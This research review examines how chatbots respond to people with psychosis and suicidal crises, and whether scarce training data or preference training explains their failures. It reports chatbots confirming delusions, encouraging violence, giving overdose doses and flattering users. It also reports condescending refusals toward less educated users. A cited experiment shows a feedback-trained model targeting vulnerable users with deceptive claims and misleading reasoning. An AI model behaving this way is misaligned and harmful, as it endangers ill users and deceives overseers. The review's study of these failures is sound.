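Researchers have used scripted tests, chat logs that users shared, and hospital records to study how chatbots respond to severely ill people. None of these studies measures training data, so they can't establish whether scarce data causes the failures they found. Most of the figures come from 2024 and 2025 models, and some newer models behave very differently.

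### Single messages with signs of psychosis

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) draws on ten guidelines and manuals for American and British clinicians to identify 17 features of good therapy, including treating clients equally, offering hope and building trust. The researchers gave language models such as GPT-4o a summary of good practice as instructions, to see them at their best. In one set of experiments, they adapted a questionnaire from the US National Stigma Studies to look for prejudice against people with mental health conditions. In the other, they examined the models' replies to signs of delusions, hallucinations, mania and suicidal thoughts.

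The models expressed stigma in the first set and gave inappropriate replies in the second, some of which encouraged delusions. Larger and newer models, as of April 2025, had the same faults. Stigma is a separate problem from misreading a message. Clinicians who show it tend to give worse care and misdiagnose more often. A model could learn stigma from text about an illness, regardless of how much of that text there was.

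A later study, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026), compares two kinds of message sent to the same version of ChatGPT. The title of Dolan's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately to psychotic delusions* (2026), which is based on that study, could be misread to mean that the free version is 26 times worse than the paid one.

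Shen and colleagues wrote 79 statements that someone with psychosis might type, covering delusions, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. For each one they wrote a control message of similar length, structure and content but without the psychotic element. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they sent every message once to the free version of ChatGPT, to GPT-4o and to GPT-5 Auto, which was then the default for paying users. They used the ChatGPT website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that most researchers instead reach models through a programming interface that ordinary users never see.

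Two clinicians scored each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written it. According to the notes to their dataset, Shen and colleagues averaged the two scores and rounded down, so when the clinicians differed by one step, the chatbot got the better score.

The 26 is an odds ratio. For the free version, the odds of a less appropriate score were about 26 times as high for psychotic messages as for control messages. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of control messages got a less than fully appropriate reply, for example, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying by 26 gives odds of about 2.9 to 1, or a 74% chance. Psychotic messages would then be about seven times as likely as control messages to get such a reply, not 26 times. The 10% is invented, but the two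 ratios differ widely whenever such replies are fairly common.

The ratio also depends on the analysis. The figure of 26 comes from analysing all three versions together, which gives 8.5 for GPT-5 Auto. Analysing each version separately gives 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5 Auto. These estimates are imprecise, and the true value for the free version could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 113. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they found no real difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, although OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer. The only meaningful difference was between GPT-5 and the free version. That difference matters because people at risk of psychosis are more likely to be poor, and so may be more likely to use the free version.

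Each ratio compares a version's replies to psychotic messages with its replies to ordinary ones, so a version that answered both badly would have a low ratio without serving ill users any better. Psychotic messages are also harder to answer well than ordinary ones. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) lists four parts of a good reply: recognising the psychosis, not reinforcing it, acknowledging the urgency and offering resources. Shen and colleagues plan to assess these parts separately, which would show whether ChatGPT was mainly endorsing false beliefs or failing to mention help.

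### Suicide, self-harm and other crises

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested how five language models reply to real and synthetic messages from 12 public mental health datasets. The researchers drew a random sample from about 240,000 messages and used 2,044 of those sampled. A language model sorted these into six kinds of crisis and a "no crisis" category. Each of the five models answered every message three times, and GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

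| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 1.2% or less |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look low partly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. Messages about self-harm and suicidal thoughts made up a quarter of the sample but accounted for about 85% of Grok's harmful replies. Grok often began these replies with a brief warning but still gave the dangerous information.

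GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, had a different fault. It often responded to suicidal users by apologising that it could not provide the help they needed and suggesting they talk to a professional. The scoring model usually rated such replies as only partly appropriate. GPT-5 nano, from August 2025, more often gave helplines and simple ways to calm down.

All five models did worse when the danger was implicit. When asked whether a person could hurt themselves without feeling pain, GPT-4o mini listed medical reasons why that can happen. When asked about fatal overdoses, Llama 4 Scout gave doses. These answers would suit a nursing student or crime writer, who might ask either question out of professional interest. As in the Adam Raine case, the difference is the user's purpose.

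The models saw each message without any history, so the test cannot show whether an earlier sign of distress would have changed the answer. GPT-4o mini was also the judge as well as one of the models tested. Its scores were within one point of the human experts' scores 84% of the time, while the experts were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Psychosis was not one of the six kinds of crisis, so a message about hearing voices would have counted as a crisis only if it also showed something such as an intention to self-harm.

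A reply can also fail by leaving out information the user needs, such as a crisis line. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) used 2,075 questions that GPT-4o wrote by combining a user's background, a topic, a situation and an emotional tone. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, answered them, and three people checked each answer for false clinical content and for omissions of this kind.

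Llama omitted something important in 36.2% of its answers about crisis and suicidality (59 of 163), compared with about 11% of its answers on all other topics and 13.2% overall. False content was less common in crisis answers (4.3%) than overall (6.5%). Checking only for false content would therefore have placed crisis among the safer topics.

The wording of the questions may explain part of this. Ni and colleagues paired questions whose answers had an omission with similar questions whose answers did not. The questions with omissions in their answers tended to describe the situation at greater length, with more subordinate clauses and unclear pronouns. When they matched the pairs on everything except topic, topic no longer made a statistically significant difference. The user's stated background, such as age, education or ethnicity, made no significant difference either. Chatbots may therefore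 answer crisis questions badly partly because distressed people write in a more complicated way. However, matching left few pairs to compare, and the questions came from GPT-4o rather than from distressed people.

### How chatbots compare with clinicians

*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues that compared models with trained people on a standard test of suicide counselling. Test-takers rate how appropriate different replies would be in 24 scenarios. The review reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than trained mental health professionals, GPT-4o did about as well as counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as untrained school staff. All three rated replies as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did. The models rated replies that people had written, so the result does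 not show that the models would write good ones.

Later models can also assess psychosis reasonably well when asked. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, watched simulated interviews with patients, while GPT-5.1 read the transcripts. A panel of three experts supplied the correct answers. GPT-5.1 was 60% accurate for schizophrenia and 76% accurate for mania, while the clinicians averaged 58% and 68%. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

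This suggests that lack of clinical knowledge is not the main reason why chatbots of that generation failed ill users. An assessor expects signs of illness and has a whole interview to find them in, whereas a chatbot usually starts with a request for something else, without being told to look for symptoms. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also noticed that models in their test could label a message as a sign of crisis and yet answer it as a neutral request for information.

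### Longer conversations and newer models

Tests that use single messages cannot detect harm that builds up over a conversation. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used 16 scripts of 12 messages each, in which a simulated user's beliefs about romance, a special mission or hidden references to himself became more extreme. All eight models tended to go along with the delusions rather than challenge them. Diel and colleagues note that the models were more likely to do so when the user expressed a delusion subtly.

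*“AI Psychosis” in Context* tested newer models in December 2025, using the conversation described earlier about reality as a computer simulation. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risk and, separately, for safe behaviour, such as offering other explanations or pointing to help. The averages below combine replies with no history, half the history and all of it.

| Model | Released | Risk | Safety |
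|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

Four of these models came out within a month of one another, yet two of them were no safer than the older GPT-4o, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. The researchers collected only one reply per model for most combinations of message and history, so small differences mean little. However, the gap between the top three rows and the bottom two is far too wide to be due to the small number of replies.

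Grok gave risky responses even without any conversation history. When a user wrote that his reflection was a malevolent being, it confirmed that he was haunted and told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* suggests that Grok took such messages as invitations to write fiction together. Many people who send such messages probably do want fiction.

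DelusionEval, published by Moore, Mock and colleagues in August 2026, tests later models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 by replaying real conversations. The original chatbots had given delusional replies in 86.2% of the turns tested for such replies. Grok 4.20, with its reasoning switched off, did so in about 70%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 11.2%. The researchers had picked conversations with bad original replies, so GPT-4o's rate of 50.3% when they ran it again is a fairer baseline than the 86.2%.

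Models that avoided delusional replies did not always protect the user. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, gave delusional replies in only about 13% of turns, but it discouraged harm in just 5.0% of the turns that called for it, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4 and 25.0% for the original chatbots. Larger models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed closeness or attachment to the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% compared with 13.6%).

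When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to a conversation, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user had voiced suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

DelusionEval replays messages that real people wrote, but it discards each new reply after scoring and takes the next message from the old log, so it cannot show whether a better reply would have changed the rest of the conversation. The project's summary adds that the replay leaves out the standing instructions and memory of real chatbots, so it may underestimate how often they behave badly. Even the newest models tested now have successors, which may do better or worse.

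### Chat logs from users with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full collection from which DelusionEval's conversations came. The collection holds 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Some volunteered through a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. Where the model was known, most chats were with GPT-4o and some with GPT-5. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

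The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and had Gemini 3 Flash label the whole collection. On a sample, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages flattered or agreed with the user. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.

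Two researchers checked every message the software had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed that 69 were about suicide or self-harm and 82 were about violence.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

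The paper's introduction gives a third as the share in which the chatbot encouraged violence, but its text also gives 17%. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because 17% is the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence. In one case, a man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

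Chatbots of this period thus discouraged suicide far more often than violence. OpenAI and other companies may have put more work into responses about suicide, which had drawn lawsuits and news coverage, but the logs are not enough to confirm this. The percentages come from few messages, several of which may be from the same person.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long, on average, after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Such messages might keep people talking, but it could equally be that people already attached to a chatbot talk for longer and are more likely to mention love.

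Unlike scripted conversations, the logs record what people and chatbots actually wrote over months. They don't show how common such conversations are, because the researchers sought out people who had come to harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also don't establish that the users had a psychotic illness, because participants described their own experience and Moore, Anthis and colleagues did not diagnose them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers more people, with 185 reports of harm, 102 of which involved delusions. Some of the reports are second-hand, and all depend on what someone remembered and chose to report.

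### What hospital records add

Hospital records include diagnosed patients whether or not they blame a chatbot for anything. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters sorted the remaining 73 people into three groups.

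In 28 patients, chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse, and the study classes these cases as AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used AI in ordinary ways, such as asking for recipes. ChatGPT appeared in the notes for 15 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis.

Seventeen of those 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the patients who used AI in ordinary ways. But 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. In 18 cases (64%) the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms the patient already had, and in six that it had become the subject of the delusion. The raters found only three cases in which it seemed to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person.

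To explain the number of first episodes, Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that early psychosis is confusing and that people in it are "hungry for answers" (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). Diel and colleagues similarly report that people in a first episode often search the web for what they are experiencing, and that chatbots can now take the place of a search engine. If so, some people may describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they see a doctor.

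The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care, including those without psychosis. The share among patients with psychosis must be higher, but the paper does not give it. Bergson and colleagues note that their figure is close to OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, not of messages.

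The true number of cases at Vanderbilt is probably higher than 28, because a case was counted only if the patient mentioned the chatbot, the clinician wrote it down and the note contained one of the search terms. But clinicians can also blame a chatbot for an episode that would have happened anyway. The notes are rarely enough to check this, because they describe the conversations second-hand.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a period that makes up a little over half of the time the study covers. Far more people were also using chatbots by then, and press reports may have prompted clinicians to ask about chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish whether GPT-4o caused the increase.

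### Evidence of benefit

Records and logs of harm contain little about people whom chatbots help, since a patient who gets useful advice from ChatGPT has no reason to report it. Surveys provide some of the missing information. Moore, Grabb and colleagues cite a survey of American adults who use language models and have a diagnosed mental health condition. Almost half had used the models for mental health support, and more than half of those found them helpful, while 9% had received dismissive, incorrect or offensive statements. In another survey, of more than a thousand users of the companion chatbot Replika, some said it had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. Such self-reports are weaker evidence when the user is deluded.

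The best replies in the scripted tests suggest how a chatbot could help someone with psychosis. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became more likely to express concern and recommend outside help as the simulated delusion deepened. The safer models often acknowledged that earlier replies in the conversation had been mistaken, so that the change would not feel like a betrayal. This approach draws on the chatbot's existing relationship with the user, which a stranger would not have. The test cannot show whether a real patient would have listened.

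Answering general questions about the illness is a less risky use of chatbots. *Large Language Models for Individualized Psychoeducational Tools for Psychosis* (Yilanli, McKay and colleagues, 2026) evaluated GPT-4's answers to 20 questions of the kind that patients and relatives ask in a programme for first-episode psychosis. Such questions are openly about psychosis, so the chatbot does not have to infer from a strange message that the user may be ill.

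Moore, Grabb and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of a language model as a therapist. It tested Therabot, which its developers had fine-tuned on selected mental health dialogues. Over four weeks, people who used Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list. Moore, Anthis and colleagues describe the participants as adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The trial excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Clinicians reviewed every message Therabot sent.

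## Is scarce data the cause, or what training rewards?

A chatbot may serve severely ill people badly because it learned from too few examples of them, because those examples contained harmful associations, or because training rewarded it for pleasing users. All three explanations may be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| | Too few examples | Harmful associations | Reward for pleasing users |
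|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | Misunderstands the message or gives a generic answer | Understands the message but treats the person as a stereotype | Understands the message but agrees when it should not |
| Stage where the error arises | Any stage that lacks examples | Mostly pretraining | Preference training |
| Effect of more text from the group | Fewer errors | Depends on what the text is like | Little change |
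| Effect of more ratings from the group | Fewer errors | Fewer errors if members object to the stereotype | More errors if members prefer agreement |

A remedy can work without revealing the cause. Suppose a developer adds a thousand conversations in which a clinician gently questions a delusion, and the chatbot stops confirming delusions. The added data made such conversations less scarce, but it also taught the chatbot to disagree, which could offset an earlier reward for agreement. More informative evidence comes from cases where a model can handle a group's questions or language but still treats its members badly.

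### When the user's identity changes the answer

A model that answers a question correctly for one person and wrongly for another doesn't lack the answer. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put short user biographies before 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and an early Claude Opus were all less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The drops in accuracy were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

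Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse these users more often than anyone else.

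Gaps in the models' knowledge cannot explain these results, but a shortage of good example answers to such people might. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that biased training text and biased ratings both contributed. They suggest the ratings may be biased because raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the ratings. Software generated most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that they were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

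In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) instead used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They added the same new question to the end of each and compared the answers that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave to different groups. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking. In some of these areas, answers to Black and White users, or to women and men, differed significantly on more than half of the questions.

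The differences did not always disadvantage the smaller group. Both models suggested lower salaries for non-White users, by just over $400 at most, but they were more likely to tell most non-White groups to see a doctor. Llama 3 suggested higher salaries for women than for men. Scarce data would more naturally cause extra errors for rare groups than this pattern, in which the models seem to apply different assumptions to different people. However, Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions on which the models were most uncertain, so ordinary questions would probably show smaller effects. The earlier chats also differed in topic, which may have influenced some answers.

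### Dialect: understanding without fair treatment

Studies of African American English provide stronger evidence that scarce data is not the only cause, because researchers have measured both how well models process the dialect and how they judge its speakers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in this dialect or in Standard American English. In one set of tests, the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning. The models then completed a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be".

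The models linked African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of Standard American English 62.1% of the time. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English.

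Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted text in African American English more accurately than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If the prejudice came only from unfamiliarity with the dialect, it should have fallen as the models got better at processing it. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

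Human feedback improved the models' associations with African Americans only when the group was named. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives that GPT-3 linked to African Americans averaged 0.22. The average was 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. For people who wrote in African American English but whose race was not stated, the average was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues note that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of this dialect and of Standard American English equally. A shortage of corrective examples can thus leave a harmful association from pretraining in place. By analogy, a chatbot might respond well to a user who says he has schizophrenia and still treat someone badly because his writing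 suggests the illness. These models are old, though, and the newest ones may not have the same prejudice to the same degree.

Scarcity and harmful examples can also occur together. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used software to search 12 open pretraining collections for African American English. The dialect made up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in the general collections, and 0.0009% in one limited to educational pages. Three native speakers then examined a sample from C4, a widely used collection of web text. Of the texts with features of the dialect, they judged that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes and 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements.

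Ten times as much of this mixture would contain ten times as many stereotyped texts, so more data alone would not correct the stereotyped portrayal. Automatic filters can make the shortage worse, since 13 of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. The measurements are rough because the three speakers hardly agreed on which texts were stereotyped and found no features of the dialect in more than half of the texts the software had selected. The dialect's true share of the data may therefore be even lower.

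Reward models can handle a dialect badly too. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, translated prompts and replies into African American English and checked whether 17 reward models still scored the better reply higher. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model gave the higher score to a refusal, but in the translated version it gave the higher score to a reply that included a PIN.

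The translation software may explain some of this, since native speakers rated its output as only moderately natural. All 17 reward models scored mainstream texts higher than their machine translations, but only six did so when people had written both versions. Still, the result suggests how scarce data and training rewards could combine. A reward model that has seen few messages from a group may misjudge replies to those messages, and the chatbot then learns from those misjudgements.

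### A chatbot trained on the approval of vulnerable users

Including a rare group's ratings can itself cause harm. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. In one scenario, a user described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and another copy of Llama supplied the rating the user might give the reply. The researchers trained the chatbot towards replies with especially high ratings and away from those with especially low ones, then collected new ratings and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. Their method needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each reply, the usual form of feedback from real users.

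At first, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. In another scenario, it had to book a ticket but the booking system returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. They called these users "gameable" and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write backgrounds that implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users had backgrounds that implied independence, and they rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while still advising the other 98% properly. It learned the same behaviour when the backgrounds did not describe the gameable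 users as gullible.

To see why so few users are enough, let *g* be the share of gameable users. The average reward is

*R* = (1 − *g*)*R*₁ + *g**R*₂,

where *R*₁ is the average rating from the other users and *R*₂ the average from gameable ones. If the chatbot can tell the two kinds of user apart, it can raise *R*₂ without lowering *R*₁. A small *g* may slow this learning, but whatever pleases gameable users still raises the total.

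If both kinds of user sent identical messages, their ratings would work like the vote on the cartel message, and the model would learn to give good advice as long as gameable users were a minority. A model that can recognise a small group can treat its members differently from everyone else. This benefits them when training rewards good replies, but it lets the model exploit them when training rewards approval.

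Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored no worse on them than before training, presumably because they contain few messages like the ones that triggered the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues also mixed in examples from two safety datasets during training. This improved the benchmark scores but reduced harmful replies only a little, even when the safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

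Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but not reliably. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The chatbot's written reasoning could also mislead anyone checking it. When a version trained with 10% gameable users wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always presented harmful encouragement as good for the user.

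The experiment shows that this can happen but does not measure how often it does. It used no real users, and the backgrounds made gameable users easier to recognise than many vulnerable people would be. User approval was the main or only source of reward, whereas companies combine it with other signals. The 2% share of gameable users is almost 30 times the 0.07% of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, although the researchers saw little sign that the effect weakened as the group became smaller. Training on gameable feedback also made Gemma 2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to Llama.

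Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people, by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. But a chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. When users rate the replies themselves, their messages give the chatbot much more information about the person rating it.

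### Approval of real chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward when training that update. Tahseen cites OpenAI's account as evidence that post-training and changes to feedback can introduce sycophancy that the pretrained model did not have.

Scarce data is a poor explanation for this episode, because text from ill people was presumably about as scarce before the update as after it. However, OpenAI had changed several parts of the training, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks. The update also affected users in general, so it isn't evidence that the model had learned to target a rare group.

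Ratings of Claude show that users can approve of replies that may distort their beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found that 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, often because they already regretted it. It was above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, as someone who has accepted a delusion has no such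 reason to complain.

Among conversations that could distort users' beliefs, the most common problem was that the chatbot agreed too much, and it rarely made things up. This fits training that rewards pleasing users better than it fits a lack of knowledge. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and a rating covers a whole conversation, so it might reflect something else the user liked. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply.

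Companies also don't have to train on raw user ratings. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Picking from more replies barely changed how often the chosen one was disempowering. The preference model therefore neither strongly favoured such replies, as raw user ratings might have, nor reliably rejected them.

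### Sycophancy without a preference for agreement

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the training data do not directly reward agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compares ways of training Tülu 3, an open model. In the official version, a GPT model judged which of several answers was better, and sycophancy fell slightly after preference training. When the researchers instead always preferred a more capable model's answers to a weaker model's, sycophancy more than doubled. They suggest that the more capable model was probably sycophantic, and that Tülu 3 learned this trait along with the better answers.

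*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also investigates the origin of sycophancy in open models. In the preference data for three of them, the chosen answer scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected one in only about 52% of pairs. A strong preference for agreement in the data therefore seems an unlikely explanation, but a slight preference can still matter if training reinforces it across hundreds of thousands of pairs.

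Based on these studies, rewarding models for pleasing users seems to be only part of the problem. A developer could remove every thumbs-up from the training data and still produce a sycophantic chatbot by training it to imitate another one. Neither result concerns people with delusions, and a chatbot may agree with them in a different way than it agrees with someone who has a mistaken opinion about history.

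### Collusion at three stages

Tahseen uses the psychiatric idea of collusion to explain why ratings and messages from ill people need special care. A clinician colludes by accepting a patient's unreliable account, even an honest one, without checking it against observation, other people's reports or known patterns of illness. If a man says a cartel is after him, a clinician might ask his sister, but a chatbot usually has only his word.

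Tahseen's account of collusion in AI systems is conceptual and contains no experiment. Tahseen sets out three conditions: nobody has assessed whether the source of the input is reliable, training or design rewards agreement with the input, and nothing checks it against other evidence. The analogy is weakest in pretraining. A model may absorb distorted accounts there, but it also learns from textbooks and research papers, and nobody rewards it for agreeing with a particular person.

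The conditions fit preference training much better, because a deluded man's thumbs-up can count as evidence of a good answer. They can also hold while the chatbot is in use. The chatbot's memory may carry his claim into later conversations, and Tahseen cites research in which memory and personalisation made models more likely to agree with users. But a model's parameters don't normally change during a chat, so any pressure to agree must come from earlier training or the product's design.

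Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, blame both human ratings and gaps in the training data. They argue that raters reward validation because it feels good in the short term. They also expect chatbots to perform worse on language unlike their training data, such as the disorganised speech of some people in psychosis or mania. They speculate that such language could cause a chatbot's safety training to fail.

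In 300 simulated conversations, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o mini play a user, whose level of paranoia varied, and another play the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. The researchers had told the chatbot which attitude to adopt, in some cases one that reinforced paranoia, so the simulation can't show whether scarce data or what training rewards would have produced that attitude.

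### Which failures each explanation covers

Scarce data best explains failures of recognition. Speech recognisers improved greatly when researchers added recordings of impaired speech to the training data, and chatbots that fail to follow disorganised writing may improve in the same way. Scarcity could also explain why a chatbot leaves a crisis line out of its answer, if few of the example answers it was trained on included one. It is a weaker explanation of why a chatbot confirms a clearly stated delusion. GPT-5.1 assessed schizophrenia about as accurately as clinicians when asked to, so models of that generation could often recognise the signs.

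Harmful associations best explain stigma, condescension and unjustified assumptions about what a person can understand, but they don't easily explain agreement with delusions. A model that had learned the stereotype that mentally ill people are irrational should, if anything, be too ready to doubt them. It might, for example, disbelieve a man with schizophrenia who really was being followed.

Training rewards are the most convincing explanation for models agreeing more with users as a conversation goes on, and for flattery such as telling users that their ideas have grand significance. Flattery and agreement were both common in the chat logs of people who reported harm. Models released within a month of one another also differed greatly in how often they encouraged delusions, although their developers could draw on much the same public web. Differences in post-training are a likely reason.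 Scarce data could still be a cause, because developers of the safer models may have added more expert examples as well as changing the reward.

The simplest cartel example requires none of the three explanations, because the two men send identical messages. Training determines only whether the model asks for the missing facts or assumes them.

The evidence suggests that post-training, more than a shortage of text about psychosis, explains how models respond to clear delusions, but this evidence is indirect. The experiment with gameable users did not simulate psychosis, the Claude ratings did not include diagnoses, and the chat logs came from people chosen because they had reported harm.

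### How to separate the causes

Researchers could begin with open models whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses such models to study ordinary sycophancy. It compares 13 versions from five model families, each with a pretrained model and at least one assistant made from it. The researchers ask each version the same multiple-choice questions with and without a prompt that names one of the answers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also traces sycophancy from pretraining to post-training.

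A similar test for psychosis could use messages that contain clear delusions. Pretrained models don't reliably answer as assistants, so the researchers could write two replies of similar length and compare the probabilities that each version gives them:

*A* = log *p*(reply that confirms the belief | message) − log *p*(reply that questions it | message).

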